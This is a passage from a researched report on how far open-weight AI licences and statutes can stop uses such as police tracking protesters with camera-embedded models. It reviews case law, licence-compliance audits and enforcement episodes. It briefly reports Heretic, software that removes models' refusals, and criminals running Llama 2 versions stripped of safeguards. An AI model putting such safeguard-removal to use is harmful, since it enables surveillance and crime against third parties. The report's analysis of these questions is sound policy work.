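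Under the second form, a court considers whether enforcing a contract would obstruct the purposes of copyright law. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), Judge William Alsup of the federal court for northern California relied on this form to dismiss claims by the social media company X against a firm that had collected and sold public posts. He objected to "a massive regime of adhesive terms" that X had imposed on hundreds of millions of people. The Llama and Gemma licences both send disputes to courts in California. Other judges there don't have to follow Alsup, but lawyers are likely to quote his reasoning to them.

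Clauses that stop users from building competing models are the most vulnerable to these arguments. Henderson and Lemley give responsible-use clauses a better chance because they concern what a person does with a model and often protect third parties. Alsup himself wrote that state privacy laws should survive. By that logic, the Gemma 3 ban on tracking people has a better chance than most terms in these licences, since it protects the privacy of third parties and gives Google no commercial advantage. But Henderson and Lemley warn that vague terms will face more scrutiny, and that even responsible-use clauses could fail if Alsup's approach spreads.

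### What a developer could win

The usual remedy for breach of contract is compensation for the claimant's own loss. If the police use Gemma 3 to list the people at a protest, the protesters suffer the harm, and Google would struggle to quantify any loss of its own. Henderson and Lemley find it unclear what remedies, if any, AI companies could seek.

Both licences let the developer terminate the agreement, after which the user has to delete the model. This is a serious threat for ordinary software, because someone who keeps copying a protected program infringes copyright. If weights have no copyright, a user who keeps them has only breached the contract a second time. Google also reserves the right to restrict use of Gemma "remotely or otherwise", but it can't do so on an offline camera.

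US anti-hacking law doesn't fill the gap. Since a 2021 Supreme Court decision, a person with lawful access to a computer system doesn't commit an offence under the main federal statute merely by using the system in a forbidden way. Some scholars have argued that removing a model's refusals could still count as hacking. Henderson and Lemley consider that a stretch, because the developer has already handed over the entire model.

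Developers may also not want to win a lawsuit enforcing their licence terms. They train models on material from other people's websites, sometimes against those sites' terms, and a ruling that such terms are enforceable would help the websites that are suing them. A defeat could strengthen the law of preemption. When Henderson and Lemley wrote, they knew of no developer that had gone to court over a responsible-use clause.

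### Signed contracts and other countries

Much of this argument concerns terms that a company posts publicly. Alsup expressly set apart "an arm's length contract between two sophisticated parties", and a supply agreement between a camera maker and an integrator can be such a contract. Henderson and Lemley accept that some terms may bind a user who actually entered into an agreement, especially in courts that follow *ProCD*. They add that corporate users may comply anyway, to avoid a long lawsuit that they would probably win.

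McCabe (2026), who spent twenty years negotiating technology deals, describes in *Shadow Derivatives* how AI vendors use service agreements to keep exclusive control of what their systems learn from customers. Copyright protects none of that learning. The best defence of these agreements is freedom of contract, which McCabe thinks has force because courts are rightly reluctant to rewrite bargains between companies.

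McCabe nevertheless wants courts to look harder at some of these clauses. His first test is whether a clause gives one party exclusive control over learning that intellectual property law leaves unowned. If it doesn't, he would have courts enforce it routinely. A promise not to track protesters gives nobody control over learning, so it should pass easily. He also observes that even large customers can rarely negotiate the standard terms on ownership and use, so fewer contracts may be truly "arm's length" than the phrase implies. But he is writing about hosted services, where a vendor can withdraw access if a customer breaks the agreement, whereas a camera maker that has already delivered its cameras has to go to court.

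Law outside the United States offers limited help. Preemption of this kind arises between US federal and state law, so a French or Indian court applying its own law wouldn't face the same obstacle. But the Llama and Gemma licences choose Californian law as well as Californian courts. On copyright, Henderson and Lemley cite research that finds similar difficulties with weights in Canada and the EU. The EU also has a separate database right, which the US lacks, but it protects collections whose items can be looked up individually, which doesn't describe a file of weights well.

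### Who in the example has agreed to what

If the street camera runs Gemma 3, and the device maker downloaded the model from an official source and clicked to accept the terms, the device maker has a contract with Google. The terms require it to put the use restrictions into its own agreements as "an enforceable provision" and give every recipient a copy of the terms. If it does so, the integrator has a contractual duty to the device maker to follow the same restrictions. If the integrator repeats the clause in its contract with the city, the city has the same duty to the integrator. The police department is then bound as part of the city, although the officer who types the instruction has not personally agreed to any of these terms.

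A contract normally gives rights only to the parties who made it. When the police start listing protesters, the integrator is best placed to complain, but it also wants the city's next order. Google wrote the ban but has no contract with the city. It could argue that the police accepted its terms by using the camera, but that argument is weak if nobody showed them the terms. Google's clearest claim is against the device maker, either for failing to pass on the ban or for allowing a forbidden use. If any contract in the chain omits the restriction, the police are probably not bound by it.

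If the device ran a Llama vision model instead, its maker would have to supply a copy of the licence and display "Built with Llama" on its website, in the product or in the documentation, so outsiders might learn which model is inside. But Meta confirms that it can't see inputs or outputs once someone has downloaded the model, and it relies on people to report violations by email. Even if Meta received a report about the protest, it might find no breach, because the city would reply that it had a legal right to film the square, which is all the clause requires.

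If the camera runs Gemma 4, sellers have no restriction to pass on. Enforcement by contract therefore works only if the camera runs an older model whose terms forbid lawful tracking, every seller passes those terms on, and someone with the right to sue is willing to do so.

### Statute instead of private terms

Henderson and Lemley conclude that legislatures should decide which uses of AI to forbid. A law goes through a political process and public scrutiny, while a company writes its terms alone and enforces them when convenient. They don't assume that legislation will be good, and they see one advantage in private terms. A US company could forbid its users to generate hate speech that the Constitution prevents the government from banning. The police camera doesn't raise this difficulty in the same way, because a legislature can limit what its own police do.

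A statute that relies on licences shares their weaknesses. California's AI Transparency Act requires certain developers to mark AI-generated content and to make their licensees preserve the marking. If a developer learns that a licensee has disabled the marking, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours. Henderson and Lemley suspect that many open-weight licences are unenforceable, and revoking such a licence may achieve little.

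Article 5 of the EU's AI Act directly bans a short list of AI practices. The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and several concern cameras. Nobody may build a face-recognition database by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or security footage. Employers and schools may not use AI to infer people's emotions from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act also bans using biometric data to sort individuals by traits such as race, religion or political opinion, with some leeway for law enforcement. Police may use live biometric identification in public places only for listed purposes, such as finding a kidnapping victim or preventing an imminent terrorist attack, and they normally need prior authorisation from a court or an independent authority.

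These rules apply whether or not anyone has agreed to them. The Act exempts much open-source software from its other requirements, but not from these bans, so an employer can't avoid them by choosing an Apache-licensed model. A European employer would generally break the law by using the emotion-reading instruction built into Live VLM WebUI, the Jetson test page, on its staff. A company that breaks a ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state decides how far its regulators can fine public bodies, such as police forces. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for national security.

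Regulators still have to discover the breach, and they can't observe how a disconnected camera is used any better than the developer can. The bans are also narrower than they appear. The officer in the example asked for descriptions of protesters and their signs. That instruction would probably fall outside all of these prohibitions, because clothing and slogans aren't biometric data and a description on its own doesn't identify anyone. Gemma 3's one-line ban on monitoring people without their consent does cover it.

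## What audits of licence compliance found

Gemma 3's ban on monitoring people can restrain a police force only if the police receive the terms along with the model. A licence is usually a text file or a web page, and anyone who passes on the weights can leave it out. Since 2025 several research teams have measured how often this happens. They compared licence labels and files on Hugging Face, where developers publish open-weight models, and GitHub, where programmers publish software.

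### How many models carry a restriction

Most popular models have a permissive licence, which doesn't restrict use. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that 61.4% of the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026 had such a licence. Apache 2.0 covered 223 models and MIT, a similar licence, covered 63. Only 21.2% of the 500 had an acceptable use policy.

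The count includes every kind of model, from text generators to VLMs, and gives the 500th model the same weight as the first, so it doesn't measure the share of cameras that run a restricted model. The count also predates Google's switch to Apache 2.0 for Gemma, so all 17 Gemma models in the sample still had a use policy.

Chae and colleagues also argue that a developer who publishes a model under Apache 2.0 has "no doctrinal room" to ban particular uses in a separate policy. Their reason is that the licence grants broad rights to use the work, sets out all the conditions for passing it on, and doesn't require users to accept any further terms.

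Alibaba's Qwen models made up 19.2% of the sample, and nearly all of them were under Apache 2.0. Alibaba also publishes a usage policy on its website, but the models' own pages don't mention it. A camera maker could download Qwen3-VL without seeing the policy, and could answer a complaint by pointing to the licence. Alibaba could ask a particular customer to sign a separate contract, but the contract would bind only that customer.

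Chae and colleagues propose a rewritten Apache licence with a use policy attached. It would no longer count as open source under the Open Source Initiative's commonly used definition, which doesn't allow licences to exclude fields of activity. Google and Meta have recently moved towards licences without such restrictions.

### From the model to the application

In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) at Queen's University in Canada studied what happens when a programmer builds a model into an application. They collected records of 1.6 million models and selected the 9,112 with more than 20 "likes". They then searched GitHub for these models' names in Python files, Python being the main programming language for AI, and checked that the code loaded the model rather than just mentioning it in a comment. This left about 136,000 projects using 6,999 models. Finally,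 they used a program called ScanCode to identify the licences in each project.

Of 362,424 links between a model and a project that used it, 35.5% had conflicting licences. In 84.9% of these conflicts, the model had a behavioural-use licence and the project had a permissive one. Behavioural-use licences, such as the Llama, Gemma and RAIL licences, grant rights on condition that users avoid listed uses. Only 0.4% of the links from models with these licences led to a project that also had one.

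These figures depend heavily on what counts as a conflict. Jewitt and colleagues wrote their own rules for behavioural-use licences. When they applied the European Commission's compatibility table, which was designed for ordinary software, the rate fell to 3.2%, and a table from an earlier study gave 1.1%. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem*, used a broader definition that counted even a mixture of MIT and Apache 2.0 as a conflict, and found conflicts in 52% of their supply chains. They reported 60 conflicts to the developers, who had confirmed 11 and fixed 8 by publication.

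A permissive label on a project doesn't prove that its programmer broke a licence. Jewitt and colleagues note that behavioural-use licences generally let programmers choose another licence for their own code, as long as they include the model's terms. Many of the projects probably contain no weights, because the audit looked for code that loads a model by its Hugging Face name, and such code typically downloads the weights when it runs. In that case the MIT label covers only the programmer's code, and the user gets the model from a Hugging Face page that may show the original terms.

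The 35.5% figure is therefore better evidence that application licences don't tell readers about the model's restrictions than that a third of these projects are unlawful. A camera maker has less excuse for omitting those restrictions, because it copies the weights into every device it sells and has to pass on the licence terms with them.

### Labels followed through 232,270 chains

In July 2026 the same group published *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of 232,270 supply chains, each consisting of a dataset, a model trained on it and an application that uses the model. They sorted hundreds of licence labels into seven categories and followed them through the chains. They use "license laundering" to mean either giving a definite licence to something built on material with no declared licence or replacing one category of licence with another.

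At least one item had no declared licence in 62.3% of the chains. In the remaining 87,639 chains, permissive licences carried over from dataset to application 95.1% of the time, while every more restrictive category did so less than 7% of the time. Behavioural-use licences carried over in 55.8% of the steps from dataset to model, but in only 4.2% of the steps from model to application.

According to *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (2023), anyone who shares StarCoder, a model that writes computer code, or a modified version of it must include the same use restrictions or similar ones. Jewitt and colleagues found 321 applications that used StarCoder and had a recognisable licence, and 314 of them had dropped StarCoder's label. Jewitt and colleagues also describe behavioural-use licences as prohibiting uses such as surveillance, which is too broad, since Llama 4's policy doesn't mention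 surveillance.

Counting chains gives popular models a lot of weight. One text-search model in the study has 21 declared training datasets and 1,656 applications, which would make nearly 35,000 chains before exclusions. The study also covers only models whose developers declare their training data, about 7.1% of the models on Hugging Face. Jewitt and colleagues don't know whether these developers handle licences better or worse than the rest.

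### Missing texts, even from the developers

Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 require anyone who redistributes the work to include the licence text and keep the copyright notices. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) checked whether those texts and notices exist at all. The study selected 28,724 supply chains in which the dataset, model and application all had permissive labels, and used ScanCode to look for a nearly complete licence text and a notice naming a copyright holder.

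| Permissively labelled items | Number checked | Licence text | Copyright notice | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models on Hugging Face | 4,077 | 4.2% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| Applications on GitHub | 16,408 | 91.9% | 76.4% | 74.2% |

The websites' design may explain the gap. GitHub users expect a separate licence file in every project, while on Hugging Face a developer usually enters the licence as one line of metadata.

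Large developers did no better than hobbyists. Among 462 models and datasets from 15 prominent organisations, only seven had both documents: three from Intel, three from the research institute Ai2 and one from Microsoft. None of Google's 116 or Meta's 133 did. An owner doesn't breach its own licence by leaving out the text, but anyone who redistributes the model or dataset then has no licence text to pass on.

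The team then took the few models that had both documents and looked for their copyright notices in applications. The notice appeared in only 121 of 2,104 cases (5.75%). The search could miss a reworded notice, and again, an application that only fetches the model may have no duty to reproduce the notice. ScanCode also examined only files with likely names, such as "LICENSE" or "README". In a test on 1,089 repositories, this shortcut found at least some of the licence information in 93.6% of them, so it can't explain a shortfall as large as the one among the models.

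Jewitt and colleagues warn that people who reuse a model without these documents may fall outside the licence and infringe copyright. That risk exists only if copyright covers the weights, which Henderson and Lemley doubt. The audit covers only licences without use restrictions, so it doesn't measure compliance with such restrictions. But it suggests that a use policy will often go missing if it depends on someone including a text file.

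### How a fine-tuned copy loses the ban

Suppose a small company downloads Gemma 3 from Google's official page, accepts the terms, and fine-tunes the model (trains it further) on pictures of streets. It uploads the result to Hugging Face, listing the licence as "apache-2.0" and leaving out Google's terms. A camera maker looking for an Apache-licensed model finds this copy, quantises it and builds it into an application whose own code is MIT-licensed, and a police force buys the camera.

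| What changes hands | Label | Is the ban on tracking visible? | Has the recipient agreed to it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, from Google | Gemma terms | Yes | Yes, the small company accepted the terms |
| Fine-tuned copy | Apache 2.0 | No | No, the camera maker saw only the Apache label |
| Camera with the application | MIT | No | No, the police saw no terms for the model |

The ban is no longer visible once the small company uploads its copy. The audits by Jewitt and colleagues wouldn't detect this, because they compare the application's licence with that of the model it loads. They would record a permissively licensed model in a permissively licensed application, and no lost restrictions.

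In *AI Supply Chain Galaxy*, Han, Shi and colleagues (2026) analysed 908,449 Hugging Face models with declared links to other models. In 8.05% of fine-tuning links, the developer had replaced a restrictive licence with a permissive one. That percentage includes links from models that already had permissive licences, so the rate among restricted models must be higher. For quantised copies, which edge devices are likely to need, the figure was 4.06%, and another 29.73% had no licence. Adapters, small add-on files that change a model's behaviour, lost their licences most often, with 56.67% having none, compared with 4.49% of the original models.

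An earlier study, *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025), similarly found that the licence changed in 14.98% of 320,065 links between a model and its derivative. When developers replaced the Gemma licence, they most often chose Apache 2.0 or MIT. Laufer and colleagues infer that pressure towards openness outweighs the fear of legal action. Han and colleagues suspect that developers who have spent money and used private data on fine-tuning honestly but mistakenly come to think the result is entirely theirs.

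Both studies rely on uploaders to name the original model. The small company could leave that field blank. In the permissive-washing audit, only 29.6% of all Hugging Face models named a base model. Researchers can sometimes infer the family from a model's behaviour. *LLM DNA* (2025) reports evidence that a Microsoft model and one from the research group LMSYS share ancestry, which their Hugging Face pages don't document. This method requires running the model and comparing its answers with those of other models, which is harder if the only copy is inside a camera.

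Google's ban still binds the small company, which accepted the terms and then broke them by failing to pass on the restrictions and a copy of the agreement. The company's Apache label can't give the camera maker rights that the company never had. If model weights have copyright, the camera maker has no valid licence to copy Google's part of the work, even if it relied on the label in good faith, and Google could sue the camera maker for infringement.

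If the weights have no copyright, which Henderson and Lemley think is more likely, Google needs a contract with the camera maker to enforce its terms, and it doesn't have one. Google could send the camera maker its terms, but the camera maker wouldn't need Google's permission and could refuse them and keep using the model. Google would probably have a claim against the small company but none against the camera maker or the police.

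### Missing notices and forbidden uses

A missing notice and a forbidden use are separate breaches, and either can occur without the other. If a farm checks its tomatoes for disease with a Llama model supplied without its licence text, the supplier may have broken the rules on notices, but Meta allows the farm's use. A police force could also monitor a protest with a camera that runs Gemma 3, and that use may be forbidden even if the camera's manual reproduces the Gemma 3 terms in full.

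The law may also treat a missing notice and a prohibited use differently. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a US appeals court held that the conditions of an open-source licence could be enforced through copyright. A duty to keep notices that name the developer fits that approach well because it applies when somebody copies or distributes the work. A ban on monitoring people, such as protesters, fits much less well and may therefore be harder to enforce.

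All these audits measured licence labels, texts and notices, and none counted forbidden uses. The 35.5% figure therefore doesn't mean that a third of applications do something their model's licence prohibits. A public repository can show that a program loads Gemma 3 and processes video, but not where the camera points or what users type.

The audits don't cover closed products. Hikvision's recorders and Qualcomm's video suite would appear in them only if the companies published their code on GitHub. Commercial device makers might comply more often than the programmers in these samples because they have lawyers and customers who ask questions. They might also comply less often, because few outsiders can check.

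Researchers have occasionally looked inside finished products. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2020) examined AI models extracted from phone apps and found 60 cases in which different companies were reusing the same model licence. Twelve companies shared one licence, which suggested illegal copying. Anyone can download phone apps from an app store, but a camera's firmware, its built-in software, may be available only to customers. Even a complete copy of the firmware wouldn't include the instructions that the police enter after installation.

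## What the record of enforcement shows

The audits counted missing labels and licence texts but did not examine how developers respond when they learn of a breach. Public evidence of their responses is limited to a handful of cases. Henderson and Lemley wrote in 2025 that no AI developer had sought money or an injunction (a court order to do or stop doing something) over its terms of use. Developers had only suspended some accounts on their own platforms, which is not possible with an offline camera because it has no account.

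In November 2024, a journalist for the AI policy newsletter Transformer asked Meta how it enforced the Llama terms and how often. Meta didn't reply, and the journalist could find no public case of enforcement (*Meta's AI 'safeguards' are an elaborate fiction*).

Henderson and Lemley's statement still seems true of open-weight models, since no such lawsuit has come to light. Transformer's finding is probably out of date, because Meta sent a legal notice to a small software project in May 2026.

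### Meta's notice to Heretic

Heretic is free software that removes a model's refusals. The project behind it also published modified copies of models, including some from the Llama family. The project announced that a firm representing Meta had emailed it a legal notice, and that the project had deleted its Llama derivatives from every repository it controlled. Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc* and AI-Radar's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response* both report this, but they are small sites that appear to rely on the project's own statement, so they amount to one source. Still, the project is in a good position to know what it received and deleted.

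The statement is partly satire. The project says it is "recanting" the models, as a heretic would, and promises that AI will remain under the control of "those who have always known what is best for humanity". Neither site reproduces the notice, so its legal basis is uncertain. AI Productivity's *Meta Sends Legal Notice to Heretic, an Open-Source LLM Project* guesses that Meta relied on the Llama licence, which is plausible because Meta's recent use policies forbid removing a model's safety measures. But Meta could also have complained about missing notices, its trademark, or its copyright in the weights.

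The breach must have been easy for Meta to detect, since the project published the models openly under its own name. Getting them deleted also took little effort, because the project gave in after an email. But the project could delete only the copies it controlled. Anyone who had already downloaded one could keep using it or upload it somewhere else. The project has since set up a copy of its software on Codeberg, a code-hosting site in Germany, and says it is working on ways to keep its models available without depending on any single host.

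The notice is the clearest known example of Meta acting against someone who modified Llama. It concerned the publication of models, so Meta didn't need to know what anyone had used them for.

### Cursor and the missing name

Two months earlier, a dispute about credit and fees had started and ended within about a day. On 19 March 2026 Cursor, an American company that sells an AI code editor, released a coding model called Composer 2. Cursor didn't mention that it had built the model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

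Kimi K2.5's modified MIT licence adds a clause requiring any commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to "prominently display" the name Kimi K2.5 in its interface. The blogger cozypet argues in *What Cursor Didn't Say About Composer 2* that Moonshot wrote the clause for precisely this situation.

An outside developer found the connection within hours, in a model identifier that Cursor's API returned with its responses. According to Vibecoded's *Cursor's Composer 2 Is Built on Kimi K2.5*, the identifier contained the name of Cursor's parent company, the string "kimi-k2p5" and "rl", short for reinforcement learning, a form of further training. Yulun Du, Moonshot's head of pretraining, then said that his team had tested Composer 2's tokenizer, which splits text into the units a model reads, and found it identical to Kimi's. Tokenizers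 trained separately by two companies are very unlikely to be identical, so the match was further evidence that Composer 2 was built on Kimi. Du publicly asked Cursor's co-founder why the company wasn't respecting the licence or paying fees.

On 20 March Moonshot's company account congratulated Cursor instead. Its statement, which Willison (2026) reproduces, says Cursor used the model through Fireworks AI, a company that hosts models, "as part of an authorized commercial partnership". Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, said Cursor was following the licence. He estimated that only a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 had gone into the base model (eWeek, *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*, 2026). Dataconomy reports that Aman Sanger, a co-founder, conceded it was "a miss" not to have mentioned Kimi.

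Du may not have known about the arrangement with Fireworks. If so, the complaint about fees was a mistake, but the missing name would still be an issue. Yuskeselieva (2026), in *Beyond the source code*, infers that the companies resolved the matter between themselves, but doesn't judge whether Cursor met the attribution clause. Outsiders can't tell whether Moonshot waived the clause in advance, forgave a breach or received something in return.

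Moonshot's next licence, which came with the Kimi K3 model in July, is stricter. Under the terms quoted by Willison (2026) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, a business that sells access to models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if its group takes in more than $20 million over 12 months. Moonshot hasn't said that the Cursor affair prompted this change. The old and new clauses protect Moonshot's reputation and income, but neither would stop a police force from using a Kimi model to watch a public square.

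### Llama in military research

In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's People's Liberation Army had adapted an early 13-billion-parameter Llama model into ChatBIT, a tool for collecting and processing military intelligence. Reuters learned of it from the researchers' own academic papers. Reuters also mentioned a paper on using Llama to help Chinese police process large amounts of data.

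Meta's policy forbids military uses, so this was a clear breach if the licence bound the researchers at all. Molly Montgomery, a public policy director at Meta, told Reuters that any PLA use was "unauthorised and contrary to our acceptable use policy", as quoted by Transformer. A few days later Meta announced that it would let the US military use its models. No further step against the Chinese researchers has become public. Meta had few good options, because the researchers already had the weights and a Californian judgment would have had little effect on the PLA.

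Transformer collected other reports of misuse. Researchers at Indiana University found hacking tools for sale on the dark web, many of which ran versions of Llama 2 without its safeguards. The security firm CrowdStrike suspected that someone had used Llama 2 in an attack on a North American financial company. Another security firm found a ransomware hacker who said he used Llama to sort through stolen data. In each case the evidence came from people investigating crime, and Transformer found no sign that Meta had enforced its policy.

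### How the surveillance tool came to light

One known case did concern surveillance. In February 2025 OpenAI reported that it had closed a group of ChatGPT accounts whose users, probably in China, were developing software to monitor social media for posts about protests in Western countries, among other topics. The users claimed in their sales material that the software supplied reports to Chinese security services. OpenAI's investigators thought the software ran at least partly on a version of Llama.

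OpenAI found the tool because its builders had used ChatGPT to debug their code and write descriptions for customers. Those requests passed through OpenAI's servers, where staff could read them. Meta, whose licence was at issue, had no comparable access to the builders' activity. If the builders had also used a local model to debug their code, the tool might still be unknown.

API-level monitoring worked here, but only for the company that ran the hosted service. OpenAI could close the accounts under its own terms, which took away the builders' coding assistant but didn't affect their copy of Llama. Meta isn't known to have done anything about the tool, and it might have had trouble proving a breach. Llama's clause on personal information makes an exception for users with a legal right, and a Chinese agency would presumably say that Chinese law gave it one. Meta would have had a stronger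 case under the policy's ban on espionage if the tool was watching people abroad for an intelligence service.

A misuse of open weights did reach a court in August 2024, when San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of websites that make fake sexual images of real people. Henderson and Lemley cite the complaint, *People v. Sol Ecom*, for its account of how people had modified open-source models for this purpose. The suit relies on California's statute against unfair business practices, so the city didn't have to show that anyone had accepted a licence. The websites were also open to the public, unlike a police camera's settings.

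### Earlier enforcement against device makers

Free software has a much longer record of enforcement. Linux, which runs most routers and televisions and many cameras, is licensed under the GNU General Public License, version 2 (GPLv2). Anyone may use and change GPL software without paying, but a company that distributes it as an executable program inside a product must include the complete source code or a written offer to supply it.

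The first important rulings came from Germany. Harald Welte, a programmer who had written part of Linux's network filtering, found his code in wireless routers from Sitecom, which had supplied neither the licence text nor the source code. In 2004 a Munich court barred Sitecom from distributing the software unless it followed the GPL. The court reasoned that a company that breaks the licence's conditions loses its permission to copy, so further sales infringe copyright. Two years later Welte took D-Link to court in Frankfurt over a network storage device. He had bought one and analysed its firmware. D-Link had agreed to stop the infringement but refused to pay his expenses and argued that the GPL wasn't binding. The court made D-Link pay for the test purchase, the technical analysis and Welte's lawyers.

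The American suits began with BusyBox, a compact set of system tools that manufacturers put in all kinds of small devices. In September 2007, lawyers for its developers sued Monsoon Multimedia, whose devices let people watch their home television from elsewhere. FOSS Force describes this as the first GPL enforcement lawsuit in the United States. It ended after about a month, when Monsoon agreed to publish the source code, appoint a compliance officer, tell customers about their rights and pay an undisclosed sum. Suits against Xterasys and Verizon followed and ended in similar settlements.

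A later BusyBox suit, against Best Buy and 13 other companies, ended more harshly for one defendant, the television maker Westinghouse Digital Electronics. Westinghouse stopped defending itself, and in 2010 a federal court in New York entered a default judgment against it. The court prohibited further distribution, awarded $90,000 in damages plus legal costs, and ordered Westinghouse to hand over its remaining televisions that contained BusyBox. Because nobody argued the other side, the judgment is weak evidence of how a contested case would end.

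*Jacobsen v. Katzer*, the 2008 appeal on open-source conditions, concerned free software for controlling model trains. Robert Jacobsen, who led the project that wrote it, discovered that a commercial competitor had copied some of the project's files and left out the authors' names and copyright notices. After he won the appeal, the lower court initially denied him an injunction because it decided he hadn't shown enough harm. The competitor settled in 2010, agreeing to pay $100,000 and stop using the files.

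### Eight years over a television

The Software Freedom Conservancy, an American nonprofit, is now testing in court whether a customer can enforce the GPL. According to PPC Land's *The Vizio open source trial*, which draws on the court papers, a Conservancy employee bought a Vizio smart television in March 2018 and found no source code with it. The Conservancy complained that August, and Vizio eventually sent six versions of what it said was the complete code. The Conservancy tried to compile each one into a running program, but none would compile fully. Vizio stopped answering in January 2020.

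In July 2021 the Conservancy bought three more models from shops and found the same software, again without source code. Vizio had a written offer, but it was in an on-screen menu that owners could open only after connecting the set to the internet and agreeing to let Vizio collect their viewing data. The Conservancy sued in October.

Some of the evidence is in the firmware. Compiled programs often keep readable text such as a name and version number, so searching the firmware can reveal BusyBox even when the manual doesn't mention it. Linux modules, the add-on parts of the system, can also carry a licence label. In *Why doesn't VIZIO just comply?* (2026), a discussion on the Linux news site LWN, one commenter reports that at least half a dozen modules on Vizio's TVs are labelled as GPL software, although Vizio has supplied no source code for them.

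The Conservancy argues that a buyer is a third-party beneficiary, someone a contract is meant to benefit even though they didn't sign it. It doesn't claim to own the copyright. Vizio replied that only copyright holders can enforce the GPL, and could quote similar statements by the Conservancy's own president from earlier years. In 2022 a federal judge sent the case back to a California state court because a promise to supply source code goes beyond copyright law. The state judge, Sandy Leal, refused in December 2023 to end the case without a trial.

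The latest rulings are mixed. Software Freedom Conservancy's *Judge Issues Tentative Ruling in Favor of SFC* (2025) describes Leal's provisional view on 4 December 2025 that Vizio owed the Conservancy the complete code, which didn't become a final order. Later that month, she ruled that GPLv2 doesn't require Vizio to let owners put modified software back on their sets while keeping the sets working. The Conservancy responded in *Judge in Vizio Case Rules on Issue Irrelevant to Rights Under Copyleft* (2025) that it had never asked for this.

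In February 2026 Leal sent the main questions to trial. *When Consumers Enforce Open Source*, a briefing by the law firm Baker Botts, says the jury will have to consider what the licence was intended to do and whether a Conservancy employee accepted Vizio's on-screen offer. The firm expects the Conservancy to struggle to prove a financial loss, because it wants the code and not money, but notes that the court could order Vizio to hand the code over. The trial date has moved from January 2026 to August and then to "late 2026". In early December the Conservancy still listed the case as ongoing, and there was no known verdict.

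### Looking for a breach inside a camera

A buyer could examine a camera in the same way. Common file formats for quantised models store the model's architecture name at the start of the file, so someone who extracts the firmware may see that it contains a Gemma 3 or Llama model. They could then check whether the maker had passed on Google's terms or displayed "Built with Llama". The maker can make this harder by encrypting the firmware or removing the name.

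Testing a camera bought from a shop doesn't reveal a forbidden purpose, because the tester will find only the factory settings. To learn that the police were using the same model to list protesters, someone would need the police department's own device, its logs or a witness.

The GPL is also easier to enforce because the manufacturer commits the breach by shipping the product, its name is on the box, and an injunction can stop its sales. An operator breaches a surveillance ban after the sale, and a suit against the camera maker would fail if it had passed on every term correctly.

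Compliance with a source-code requirement is also easier to check. The Conservancy could tell that Vizio's six deliveries were inadequate because the code wouldn't compile. If a police force promised Google that it had stopped tracking people with Gemma 3, Google would have no equivalent test.

A model's use policy has fewer potential enforcers than Linux's licence, and they may have less reason to act. Thousands of programmers hold copyright in parts of Linux, and the Software Freedom Conservancy exists partly to defend the rights of people who buy devices. In the summer of 2026 it raised more than $250,000, some of it to employ a full-time litigator. Its *Become a Sustainer Now!* names 3D printers as the next target. A model's use policy usually has one owner, a company that may hope to sell other services to the same camera makers and governments. No organisation like the Conservancy is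 known to buy cameras and check what their models are doing.

A win against Vizio might help a protester a little if she argued that she was a third-party beneficiary of Gemma 3's ban on tracking people without their consent, since the ban protects people in her position. Californian courts ask, among other things, whether benefiting the third party was a motivating purpose of the contract. She would have a stronger argument on that point than most people who aren't party to a licence, but a developer can write terms that exclude such claims. She would also have to find out which model was in the camera and what the police had asked it to do.

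### The cases by what was at stake

| At stake | Case | How the breach came to light | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Jacobsen v. Katzer | Author found his project's files in a rival product | $100,000 settlement in 2010 |
| Attribution and commercial terms | Cursor and Kimi K2.5 | Model name in API responses, then a tokenizer test | Moonshot called the use authorised; terms private |
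| Distribution | Sitecom | Welte found his code in its routers | Injunction in 2004 |
| Distribution | D-Link | Test purchase and firmware analysis | Order to pay costs in 2006 |
| Distribution | BusyBox suits | Devices shipped without source code | Mostly settlements; one default judgment |
| Distribution | Vizio | Purchased televisions and failed compilations | Awaiting trial |
| Distribution (legal grounds unclear) | Heretic | Models published openly | Project deleted its Llama derivatives |
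| Use | Chinese military research with Llama | Researchers' own papers | Public objection from Meta |
| Use | Social media surveillance tool | Builders' requests to ChatGPT | OpenAI closed accounts; no known action by Meta |

No developer is known to have acted against anyone for using an open-weight VLM to monitor people. The social media tool is the only entry built for surveillance, and it read posts rather than camera footage. The policing paper that Reuters mentioned comes close, but it was also about processing data, and Meta's public reply addressed the army.

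Some enforcement may have happened privately and left no public record. The Conservancy and Vizio exchanged letters and code for about a year and a half before Vizio went silent. If one of the six code deliveries had compiled, there would probably have been no lawsuit and few people would have heard of the dispute. Google or Meta may have written to a camera maker, and the maker may have quietly changed its product. A developer has less reason than a campaigning nonprofit to publicise such a success, because it would have to admit that its model had been used to watch people. Court filings are usually public, so the lack of any known lawsuit is better evidence than the lack of any known letter.

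## What experiments show about refusals

A licence restrains an operator only if somebody learns of a breach and acts on it. Refusals work without that oversight, even in a camera with no network connection, because the model itself declines the request. But they help only if models refuse surveillance requests, and still do so after a device maker has compressed the models to fit the hardware.

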